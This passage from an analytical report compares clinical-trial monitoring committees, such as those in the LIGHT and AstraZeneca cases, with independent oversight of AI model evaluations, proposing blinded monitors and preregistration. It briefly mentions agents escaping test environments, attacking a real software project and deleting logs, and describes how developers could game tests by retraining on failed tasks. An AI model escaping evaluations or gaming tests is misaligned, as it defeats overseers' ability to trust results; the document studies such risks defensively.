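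A developer who wants to be able to rerun a test can also plan for it. Suppose the developer in the running example allows up to three runs but lowers the cut-off from 4 failures to 3. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of passing at least one run is 2.7%, almost the same as for a single run with the original cut-off. An agent with a true rate of 2% now passes 82% of the time instead of 63%, though testing it takes about 380 attempts on average.

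A log is less useful if the developer can practise elsewhere first. Wohnig and colleagues propose keeping the questions secret until the test begins and running every model in a sealed environment that records and cryptographically signs all inputs and outputs. The question writers would also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers in advance, so that any later change could be detected. This would prevent most secret practice, but it requires the developer to let someone else control the test.

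A developer can fix one-sided error checking with less work by deciding what to review before anyone sees the score, and by including recorded passes as well as recorded failures. In the earlier example, the developer could review all 10 recorded failures and a random 50 of the 190 recorded passes. On average, the sampled passes would include about one of the four missed failures, and multiplying by 190/50 would give an estimate of about four. When a review finds a fault in the grader, the developer should regrade every model in the comparison, including those whose scores looked fine.

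Finally, developers should keep superseded values next to the new ones, with the date, the model version, the reason for the change and how they found the error. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a changelog. In the example above, an entry might read "3%, corrected from 5% after a review of recorded failures only", from which a careful reader could infer that the new figure is probably too low.

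## Monitoring committees and secret interim results in clinical trials

A log of test runs or a dated changelog lets outsiders check a developer's choices afterwards, but the developer still sees every result first. Many clinical trials keep interim results from the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. A monitoring committee of outside experts examines them instead.

Outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed monitoring committees for clinical trials in 1967. According to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the advisers reasoned that someone had to watch the accumulating results to keep patients safe, but that the people who designed and ran a trial could not be fully objective about its results.

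The FDA's document is a draft, still listed as not in effect in July 2026, so the agency's 2006 guidance continues to apply. Neither version is binding. US rules require a committee only for some emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk serious illness or death. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, also leaves the choice to the sponsor. Under its current guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), a sponsor "may" establish a committee to assess a trial at intervals and recommend whether to continue, modify or stop it (quoted in ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*).

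### Who sits on a committee and how it works

The sponsor usually appoints the members, sometimes together with a steering committee that oversees the running of the trial. Most members are doctors who specialise in the disease. At least one is a biostatistician, and the committee for a particularly risky trial may also include an ethicist. The sponsor pays the members, but they should have no other current financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. The leading experts on a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it, and the FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence would exclude them.

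A written charter sets out when the committee meets, what data it receives, who may attend and when it may recommend stopping early. Every member should agree to it before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter should keep the committee from redesigning the trial after seeing the results, since it could then steer the trial towards whatever looked promising. Charters have grown longer over the years. *Data Monitoring Committees* (Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets, 2018) favours charters that state principles and leave room for judgement, and committees that decide by consensus instead of voting.

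Committee meetings usually have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and the trial's doctors can discuss practical matters with the committee, such as slow recruitment, dropouts and late data. The sponsor and doctors leave before the closed session, in which the committee compares the treatment groups' outcomes. Only the statistician who prepared the comparison stays with the committee.

The statistician who calculates the results by group should work for neither the sponsor nor the committee. If one of the sponsor's employees did it, someone at the sponsor would know the results. Because the outside statistician knows them, he or she has no say in any change to the trial. The committee's own biostatistician interprets the figures and takes part in the decision.

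Even figures that combine both groups can reveal the result. Fleming and his colleagues describe a cancer trial in which doctors expect 15% of patients on standard treatment to survive for two years. If 25% of all the patients have survived and the groups are the same size, survival on the new drug must be about 35%. They therefore recommend showing combined outcomes only to people who need them, for example to check whether the trial is large enough.

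Some sponsors go further and label the groups A and B so that even the committee doesn't know which is receiving the treatment, which can be dangerous. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats, the committee did not learn which group was which until there had been 33 sudden deaths in the group taking the drugs and 9 in the other. It then quickly recommended stopping the trial, but Fleming and colleagues believe the labels may have delayed that recommendation. They also object to showing committees only the side effects. A drug that prevents blood clots will cause some bleeding, and a committee cannot judge whether the bleeding is acceptable without knowing how many heart attacks the drug prevented.

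After most meetings the committee recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It may also recommend a pause, a lower dose, new warnings to patients or an early end. Before recommending an early end because the treatment works, it checks the results against stopping boundaries set in advance. The FDA says stopping for harm usually requires less evidence. When nothing needs to change, the committee's report to the sponsor can be a single sentence, which avoids hinting at the results. The sponsor makes the final decision in every case, so the committee's power depends on the sponsor's willingness to follow its advice.

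### The argument for secrecy

The case for keeping interim results from the sponsor rests on four premises:

1. Early results are unstable.
2. People who know them change their conduct.
3. The sponsor has a stake in the outcome.
4. Someone must watch for harm while the trial is running.

An independent group should therefore see the interim results, and the sponsor should not.

Publishing early results can damage a trial by changing how patients and doctors behave, which can spoil the later data that would have corrected those results. Patients who believe the drug works may leave the trial to get it elsewhere, and doctors may stop referring new patients. An FDA spokesman quoted in BioSpace's *Orexigen’s Failure to Keep a Lid on it* said that doctors who know the results may also report side effects less objectively. Imprecision alone would not justify secrecy, because a sponsor could publish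 the early results with a wide confidence interval.

The sponsor's stake in the outcome would matter even if interim results never leaked outside the company. A sponsor that sees the results has a reason to finish early if its drug is ahead, or to change what the trial measures if it is behind. Keeping the results secret from the sponsor also protects an honest one. If another trial reveals a new danger, the sponsor can change its own trial in response without anyone suspecting that it is trying to rescue a failing drug.

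The fourth premise rules out keeping results secret by having nobody look at them until the end. It also leads to the argument's hardest problem, which is that a patient on placebo might well want to know that the other group is doing better, but the committee will not tell them until the evidence is strong. The usual defence is that weak early leads often disappear, and that the committee is looking out for patients in the meantime. The strength of that defence depends on how unstable early results are and on whether disclosing them spoils the rest of a trial. The LIGHT trial gives evidence on both.

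### The LIGHT trial of Contrave

Contrave combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion, to help people lose weight. In its first trials it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate. Two other obesity drugs had already left the market because they harmed the heart, so the FDA required Contrave's maker, Orexigen, to test its effect on the heart before selling it. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports on that trial, which randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients to the drug or a placebo and counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease.

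The trial had two stages. After about 87 of these events, Orexigen could apply for approval if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk. The trial would then continue to 378 events to test whether the results also ruled out a 40% increase. The company needed the first results for its application, so the monitoring committee could not be the only group to see them. Within the company, a written plan limited access to a small team that would take no further part in the trial.

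In November 2013 the committee released the results from the first quarter of the planned events. There had been 35 events on Contrave and 59 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.59, a 41% lower rate of events on Contrave, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.90. This ruled out a doubling of the risk and seemed to show that the drug protected the heart.

The results themselves gave good reasons for doubt. The interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, while the trial's first planned test for a benefit, at the halfway point, required about 0.003. Most of the gap also came from patients who had stopped taking their tablets, and a drug is unlikely to protect people mainly after they stop. Patients still on treatment had 23 events on Contrave and 30 on placebo. Among those who had stopped, 1 patient in the Contrave group had died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 12 in the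 placebo group.

Orexigen let more than 100 people, including its board of directors, learn the interim results. Its chief executive, Michael Narachi, had argued beforehand that rules written for large companies did not suit a small one. "Me as a CEO of a small team, I have to see it," he said, according to PharmaLive's *Orexigen CEO Pledged To Keep Data Secret, But Not From Himself*. His argument has some merit, since a small company can hardly decide whether to apply for approval without its chief executive, but it does not explain why so many other people were given the results.

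The FDA approved Contrave in September 2014. But it ruled that because so many people knew the results, LIGHT could no longer serve its main regulatory purpose, which was to show whether the drug raised the risk by 40%. Orexigen would have to run another trial for that, although the FDA encouraged it to continue LIGHT. The company had not yet published anything, so sharing the results too widely in private was enough to make the trial unusable for this purpose.

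The results became public through a patent. Investors later sued, and the Ninth Circuit's *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018) sets out their allegations, which the court had not tested. According to the complaint, Orexigen put the results in a confidential patent application in July 2014, a month after the FDA had warned its executives that the figures were likely to change, and later asked the patent office to publish the application. On 3 March 2015 the patent came out and Orexigen described the results in a filing for investors. Its shares rose from $5.79 to $7.64 by the end of the day. Fleming, who chaired the monitoring committee, and his co-authors write that securities rules did not require the disclosure.

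The same day, the committee took its second planned look at the data, after half of the 378 events. The total was now 90 on Contrave and 102 on placebo. Subtracting the first quarter of events leaves 55 on Contrave and 43 on placebo, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

| Period | Events on Contrave | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
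| Second quarter | 55 | 43 | about 1.29 |
| Total at the halfway look | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |
| After the halfway look | 29 | 22 | about 1.3 |
| Final total | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

The apparent protection had nearly disappeared by the time the public heard of it, but the later events don't show that Contrave is harmful. If the drug had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 55 to 43 would occur about 27% of the time. NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015) reports that Steven Nissen, who chaired the trial's steering committee, said nobody could tell whether the early advantage had been luck or the drug became riskier with long use.

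The monitoring committee, unaware that the company was publishing the first results, recommended that the trial continue with its results kept secret. After the first results were published, the steering committee decided to end the trial. It also wanted to publish the halfway results, because patients might be taking Contrave in the mistaken belief that it protected their hearts. Six weeks of negotiation with the companies followed. According to the investors' complaint, an Orexigen executive told analysts on 8 May that the trial was continuing. On 12 May the companies announced its end without giving the halfway figures, and Nissen's hospital published them separately. Orexigen's shares fell 14% to $5.93, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015). That was close to their price before the patent.

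Nissen also complained, according to NEJM, that Orexigen had been "perfectly willing to allow" publication of the good results but not the later ones. That would be selective updating as well as a breach of secrecy. Much of the published account comes from Nissen and Fleming, who were in open dispute with the company and had proposed the two-stage approach to approval, but the event counts are the same whichever side is right.

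### Did LIGHT have to stop?

Nissen believed that the trial could not go on, because patients could now leave it and buy the drug, and doctors who had read of a 41% reduction in risk would hesitate to keep anyone on placebo. Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, and Bruce Psaty disagreed. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports their view that the investigators could have published the halfway results to correct the false impression and then continued the trial.

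Sharfstein and Psaty's proposal has some merit, because the steering committee published the halfway results anyway. A patient who saw 90 events against 102 would have had little reason to leave the trial out of concern for their heart. But the FDA had already said that it would not accept LIGHT as proof on the 40% question. After two years, only 27% of the Contrave group and 17% of the placebo group were still taking their tablets, so the two groups were becoming more alike and the trial was becoming less able to answer that question. Continuing would probably have produced useful evidence, but not the definitive answer that regulators wanted.

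LIGHT ended with 243 of its 378 planned events. The final interval for the hazard ratio was 0.65 to 1.38, with the upper end just below the limit of 1.4. Nissen and colleagues still refused to conclude that Contrave had met the limit, because the plan did not allow that conclusion at such an early stage and the disclosure had forced an unplanned stop.

Orexigen began a second trial, CONVENE, to replace LIGHT, but ended it in 2016 after its partner Takeda left, according to Scrip's *Third Time's The Charm?*. *Scientific conclusions*, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), notes that a third trial had still not begun in November 2019. The EMA then rejected the manufacturer's proposal to use existing health records instead. The third trial, INFORMUS, started in January 2024, and its results are due by the end of 2028, fifteen years after the committee's first look at LIGHT. In 2025 the EMA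 concluded that Contrave's effect on the heart after more than a year of use was still uncertain. It advised patients to stop after a year unless they had kept off at least 5% of their starting weight.

The disclosure did not cause all of this delay, since a commercial partnership also failed and the drug's owners were slow to start again. But LIGHT already had thousands of patients and nearly two thirds of its planned events, and no other trial has yet replaced it.

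The breach could also have harmed other companies. According to AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Sharfstein and Psaty warned that repeated leaks might force the FDA to require complete safety trials before approving any such drug. Patients would then wait years longer for treatments that turn out to be safe. Two diabetes drugs, saxagliptin and alogliptin, had gone through the same two-stage process without a similar breach, so the arrangement can work when the sponsor keeps to it.

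### AstraZeneca's vaccine trial

In March 2021 a monitoring committee objected to AstraZeneca's announcement of results from its COVID-19 vaccine trial. The trial included about 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. Two-thirds received the vaccine and the rest received a placebo. On 22 March the company announced that the vaccine reduced the rate of symptomatic disease by 79%, based on 141 cases. The figure came from a prespecified interim analysis, so secrecy rules allowed AstraZeneca to publish it.

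That night the committee wrote to AstraZeneca and to the US government agencies supporting the trial. It had seen newer data showing an efficacy between 69% and 74%, and it accused the company of choosing the most favourable figures over the most recent and complete ones. Early the next morning, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the committee's concern public, although committees normally settle such disagreements in private.

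AstraZeneca replied that the 79% came from an analysis planned in advance, with data up to 17 February. It said the newer results, which it was still checking, looked consistent with that figure, and promised to publish them within 48 hours. On 25 March it announced the primary analysis, the main one in the trial's plan. Efficacy was 76%, based on 190 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 82%.

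This was a reasonable defence. A fixed cut-off date stops a company from choosing the day when its results look best, and checking the data takes time. Publishing an unchecked running total would have been risky too. The new figure was only three points lower, well within the margin of error, and above the committee's range. In both analyses the vaccine appeared to prevent severe disease completely.

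The committee also had a point. With two vaccinated people for each person on placebo, the published percentages imply that vaccinated people accounted for about 42 of the 141 cases in the first analysis and about 62 of the 190 in the second. Of the 49 cases added between the two, roughly 20 were in vaccinated people and 29 in people on placebo, which corresponds to an efficacy of about 65%. These cases are too few to show that protection was falling, but they explain why the overall efficacy estimate was moving down.

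AstraZeneca also said on 25 March that 14 cases were still waiting for experts to confirm them. The efficacy would have been about 70% if all 14 had been in vaccinated people, and about 78% if all had been in the placebo group. These unconfirmed cases may explain part of the gap between the company's figure and the committee's. The trial's full report, published in September 2021, gave an efficacy of 74%, based on 203 cases. This was at the top of the committee's range.

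AstraZeneca's mistake was to present the 79% efficacy figure by itself more than a month after the data cut-off. It could have given the cut-off date and said that newer, unconfirmed data suggested a somewhat lower figure, or waited three days. Either way, it could still have reported good results and would have avoided a public dispute over an effective vaccine.

Orexigen disclosed a result that should have stayed secret. Even with every caveat and the latest figures, its announcement would have told patients and doctors how the trial was going while the trial still depended on their not knowing. AstraZeneca was entitled to publish its result, but the result it disclosed was already out of date, and a fuller announcement would have solved that problem.

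Monitoring committees are better equipped to prevent errors like Orexigen's, because charters and closed sessions control who sees the results. The committees have little control over what a sponsor says once it has the results. AstraZeneca's committee could correct the record quickly because a government agency was willing to publicise the committee's objection. In a purely commercial trial, committee members who speak out may be sued for breaking their confidentiality agreements. Fleming and colleagues suggest that an impartial mediator could hear both sides in such a dispute and decide what the public should be told.

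## Whether independent monitoring carries over to model evaluation

The case for keeping interim results from a drug's sponsor rests on four premises: early results are unstable, people who know them act differently, the sponsor has a stake in the outcome, and someone must watch for harm during the trial. Whether these premises hold for AI depends on the kind of evaluation. In an automated benchmark, software runs a model on fixed tasks and usually grades it too. In red-teaming, people look for ways to make a model misbehave. A study with human participants measures what people can do with a model's help.

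### Are early results unstable?

Early results are unstable in all three, but this matters less for benchmarks because they finish sooner. A heart drug trial may take years to collect enough events, while all the attempts in a benchmark may take only days, so a developer who distrusts an early score can usually wait for the remaining attempts.

In red-teaming, one successful attack proves that an attack exists, whatever later tests find, but a report that nobody has found an attack yet can become false the next day. Studies with human participants are the most like clinical trials because they are slow and often produce few successes.

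### Does knowing the results change anyone's conduct?

News that a drug works can lead patients to leave a clinical trial. Benchmarks don't have this problem, because the tasks and a saved version of the model stay the same after someone sees the score. But the risk that the sponsor will act on interim results is more serious than in medicine. A developer who sees a bad interim result can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or drop the test, while a drug company can't alter the molecule halfway through a trial and continue as if it were testing the same drug.

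Suppose the agent in the running example takes the forbidden action on 5% of all possible tasks, and always on the same ones. After 100 tasks, the developer looks at the results and trains the agent to behave on the tasks it failed, which changes nothing else. The developer then reruns those 100 tasks, now without failures, and runs the other 100. The agent passes if it fails at most 4 of the other 100. The probability of passing is 44%, compared with 2.6% without the retraining, yet the agent still misbehaves on 5% of new tasks. Neither a spending function nor an e-process corrects this error, because the model changed during the test run. Withholding the first 100 results from the developer would prevent it.

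Red-teamers use what has worked so far to decide what to try next, so hiding their own results from them would make them worse at finding faults. But if the developer also sees those results and blocks each attack as soon as someone finds it, the testers are attacking a new version every few days, and their overall success rate doesn't describe any single version.

The worry from clinical trials applies fully to studies with human participants. People who believe that AI helps may give up if they are assigned to work without it, as METR's study of software developers showed.

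### Stakes and harm

An AI developer has at least as much at stake in its evaluations as a drug company has in its trials, and fewer outsiders help produce the results. In a large drug trial, hospital doctors treat the patients and an outside statistician compares the groups. An AI developer may write the tasks, run the attempts, choose the grader and announce the score itself.

The premise about harm applies least well to model evaluation. In a heart drug trial, the harm and the outcome are often the same event, so anyone watching for harm also learns how the trial is going. Most benchmarks put nobody at risk unless the agent gets out of the test environment, as happened in AISI's evaluations in July 2026. Someone has to watch for that while the test runs, but in a capability test they need to see only the agent's actions, not the running score. Watching for harm is harder to separate from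 tracking results when the test counts misbehaviour, because the watcher then sees every failure.

Secrecy is also riskier in model evaluation than in most drug trials. Patients outside a trial usually can't get an unapproved drug, but millions of people may already be using the model under test. If a monitor finds a serious danger, keeping it from the developer delays the repair. A monitoring committee for AI would therefore need a rule for disclosing such dangers quickly.

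### A trial of novices in a laboratory

The clinical model fits best when the evaluation is itself a trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 used the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 people used the internet alone. The participants worked with harmless materials in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The AI models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

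The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 of 77 (16%) | 14 of 76 (18%) | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 14 of 77 (18%) | 9 of 76 (12%) | 0.192 |
| All three | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |

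The main result shows no benefit from AI, but two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues did not plan that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the interval alone suggests. The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

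Most of the main analysis was prespecified. The team registered the trial before the participants began, and registered a detailed statistical plan after the start but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. It also made several changes along the way:

- On the second day, after low success rates in a preliminary pipetting task, it added an easier standard that let people move on.
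- When very few people completed the core tasks, it replaced the planned statistical test with an exact one.
- After the sessions ended, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the small quantities of DNA it had supplied made the original unrealistic.

The first two changes responded to interim results. The people who looked at those results did not know which group each participant was in, which made it hard to favour either side, and an ethics board approved every amendment to the protocol. Even so, anyone who knew the total number of successes across both groups knew that the expected benefit had not appeared. The team had planned for 40% of the AI group to complete all three tasks, but only nine people in the whole trial did. If all nine had been in the AI group, its success rate would still have been under 12%.

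Hong and colleagues describe no planned interim comparison of the two groups and no monitoring committee. However, an outside statistician assigned participants to groups, and an independent three-member committee decided who had attended enough sessions without knowing which group they were in. The funders had no authority over the design, but two of them each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. One of the two was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an interest in the result.

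A monitoring committee would probably have added little. The trial lasted eight weeks, the materials were harmless, and the team assigned all 153 people at once, so early results could not have discouraged later recruits. The two groups also worked in separate rooms. A committee could have recommended a longer trial once it was clear how few people were succeeding, but the team could have made that decision from the two groups' combined figures. The case for a committee would be much stronger if a developer paid for a longer trial of an unreleased model and could use a reassuring early result to justify launching it.

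The AI group's treatment changed during the trial, a complication with no close equivalent in drug trials. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. This was within the rules, because the trial's definition of AI access covered newer models from the same companies. But the result applies to access to whichever models were available that summer rather than to any particular model.

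### Who comes nearest to a monitor today

METR is probably the closest equivalent to a monitoring committee, although it mostly reviews work that a company has already done. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it does use large numbers of free tokens from them.

METR's reviews can be critical. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that models automating research posed very low catastrophic risk. METR published both its original review and an updated one and explained the differences, as evaluators should when they revise their work.

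METR's most extensive look inside a single company was its study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

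Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check the reasoning. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report said so.

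The same visit let METR correct a statement that was defensible but made the position look clearer than it was, as AstraZeneca's monitoring committee had done. Anthropic's public risk report for August 2026 said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

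Anthropic announced wider access on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The announced terms limit redactions more than those of the August-to-October assessment. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and says there that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

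Government institutes such as AISI run their own tests, so they see results as those tests progress. But AISI depends on developers for access before release, and Anthropic reportedly gave it none for Mythos 5.1. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to use independent external evaluators in many cases. These evaluators also usually run separate tests instead of monitoring the developer's.

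| Body | Who pays | Who grants access | What it sees during a test run | Can it publish without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical monitoring committee | The sponsor | The sponsor, under a charter | Results by group, which the sponsor does not see | Usually not |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic | Its own tests, and whatever Anthropic shares of the company's | Yes, but Anthropic can require redactions |
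| AISI | The UK government | The developer | Its own tests | It publishes some results, but the terms are unclear |
| Evaluators under the EU code | Varies | The developer | Mainly their own tests | Depends on the agreement |

None of these arrangements keeps a developer from seeing the interim results of its own tests, and preventing that is the main purpose of a clinical committee. METR has more freedom to publish than most clinical committees, but it sees only part of what Anthropic sees, and sees it later.

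Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The bodies that might check developers also depend on one another, since AISI is among METR's donors and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice.

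Gyges is right about authority, but clinical committees have little of their own either. They rely on regulators such as the FDA, which refused to accept the LIGHT trial as proof after Orexigen's breach. A developer that looks at its safety results too early usually faces no comparable penalty, so giving someone the power to reject those results would matter more than changing who sits on a committee.

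A company's own governance could supply part of that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, could request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). A trust with that power could also insist on a blinded test, although it would still be part of the company.

### Registering a test before running it

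Preregistration means filing a study's plan with an outside registry before any results are in. It carries over almost unchanged to model evaluations run as trials with human participants, as Hong and colleagues showed, but it is a much weaker safeguard for benchmarks. An investigator can hardly run a whole drug trial in secret before registering it, but a developer can run a benchmark privately overnight, register the plan in the morning and publish a second run. If the model behaves the same way on each task every time, the second run will repeat the first.

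Registration therefore needs tasks that the developer has never seen, such as the secret questions that Wohnig and colleagues propose. The plan would also have to state which changes to the model end the test, since developers, unlike drug companies, can change their product in an afternoon. Red-teamers cannot list their attacks in advance, but they can register the model version, the number of testers, the hours available and what counts as a successful attack. Readers could then tell how long a team had searched if it found nothing.

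A blinded version of the running example would combine registration with a monitor. An outside group writes 200 new tasks, runs them on a fixed version of the agent, and applies the corrected two-look rule. It tells the developer only whether the test has ended or continues. After 100 attempts, "continue" means the agent has failed at least once. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% gets that result 87% of the time, so the developer learns little from it.

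### Objections to a blinded monitor

Cost is a reasonable worry if monitoring means the kind of work METR did at Anthropic, which took one person about 28 weeks. Holding back a score takes far less time. Most of the expense would be in writing new tasks, which developers need anyway if they want results on tasks they have not trained on. Funding for outside evaluation also exists. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

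A committee that meets every few months is too slow for model evaluation, where a whole test run may take a week. Clinical committees meet partly to weigh benefits against side effects, which takes judgement. In the running example, however, the decision only requires comparing a count with a cut-off, which software can do in seconds. People would need to be on call only for surprises, such as an agent that escapes its test environment.

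The secrecy objection is that a monitor would see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and other commercial information. A monitor needs neither, because it can send tasks to the model on the developer's servers and record the answers. But the developer could then read the tasks and answers in its own logs. It would have to agree not to look, and someone would have to check that it kept to the agreement.

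Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information but treats both incidents as near-misses. To limit leaks, METR (2026) restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. A monitor that held only tasks and grades would have less worth stealing than one with employee-like access, although a leak of the tasks would ruin the test.

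The shortage of qualified people is a harder problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence. These problems are connected, because experts in a small field tend to have close ties to the companies. The FDA faces the same difficulty with specialist doctors. Splitting the work would help. Writing a good test of virus design takes rare expertise, but an ordinary statistician can apply a stopping rule, and many statisticians have no connection to AI companies.

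The most serious objection is that developers need interim results to make their models safer. An engineer who learns that an agent deletes its logs should start fixing the problem that day. A rule that hid every safety result until the end of testing would do more harm than good. Developers should therefore be blinded only to the results of the final test, the one they will cite as evidence that the model meets a limit. During development, engineers can check results as often as they like on tasks set aside for that purpose. If the model fails the final test and the developer changes the model, the new version needs a new set of tasks.

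Even a final test covers only one version of a model on one date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at intervals is more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing a single model at its public release. Companies also use some unreleased models internally, and a blinded test at launch would come too late for those. The developer would have to run the test before its staff began to rely on the model, when the pressure to look at results early is just as strong and fewer outsiders know that there is anything to test.

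## When to report an interim result, and what to say

Registration and monitoring control who sees an interim result and how early, but someone will sometimes have an important result before the test is finished and have to decide whether to publish it. That decision depends largely on how people will respond, because a warning leads them to take precautions and a reassurance leads them to drop precautions or never take them.

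### Why a warning needs less evidence

The argument for treating warnings and reassurances differently has three premises:

1. A mistaken warning mostly costs time and money, and the developer can lift the precaution when the remaining results arrive. A mistaken reassurance can lead to harm that nobody can undo.
2. One attempt can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but no single attempt can prove that it is unable to.
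3. Developers usually gain from good news, so they are more likely to stop at a reassuring interim result and announce it than to do the same with an alarming one.

A developer should publish a warning as soon as the evidence justifies a precaution, but publish a reassurance only when it has the evidence its plan required.

Weak evidence can justify a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the agent is over its safety limit. It is worth taking if the probability that the agent is over the limit exceeds 1/20, or 5%. A developer who puts that probability at 10% should take the precaution, even though the agent is probably within the limit.

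By the same reasoning, the developer should lift the precaution once the probability falls below 5%. Someone who trusts their own probabilities therefore needs only one cut-off. Publication needs two, one for warnings and one for reassurances, because outsiders can't check the developer's probabilities and know that the developer chose when to speak. They can, however, check the error rate of a prespecified test. If a result is too good for a warning but too incomplete for a reassurance, the developer can say only that the test is continuing.

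A single attempt can't show how often a model misbehaves. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% is within the 5% limit, yet it has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in its first 20 attempts. Warnings about rates must therefore also meet a threshold, though a lower one than reassurances do.

### Thresholds for the running example

The developer can set such a threshold using the critic's bet on a failure rate of 10%, in which each failure doubles the evidence and each clean attempt shrinks it by about 5%. The developer publishes a warning when the evidence reaches 5, but reports that the agent has breached the limit only if the evidence reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false warning stays below 1/5, and that of a false report of a breach below 1/20, however often anyone checks.

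| Attempts so far | Failures needed for a warning | Failures needed to claim a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 12 |

The chance of a false warning is at most 20% for an agent exactly at the 5% limit. For an agent with a true rate of 2%, the chance of a warning at any point in 200 attempts is only about 0.3%. If a developer ran 20 evaluations of agents with this 2% rate, the chance of at least one false warning would be at most about 7%.

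By 100 attempts, a warning requires 10 failures, as many as an ordinary 5% test with a single look would need to establish a breach. The requirement is this high because the developer checks after every attempt. A developer who wants earlier warnings can lower the threshold from 5 to 3, but will get more false warnings. To announce a pass, the developer still has to use the corrected two-look rule.

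### Three objections

The first objection is that a false alarm can deprive the government of evidence about new models, as well as waste time and money. After an agent attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity only on 1 October. That alarm was justified, but a false one could have caused the same two-month gap in evidence.

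Restricting a model can also hurt people who use it for protection. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and withdrawing it by mistake would deprive defenders of a tool. So precautions should be as narrow as the suspected danger allows.

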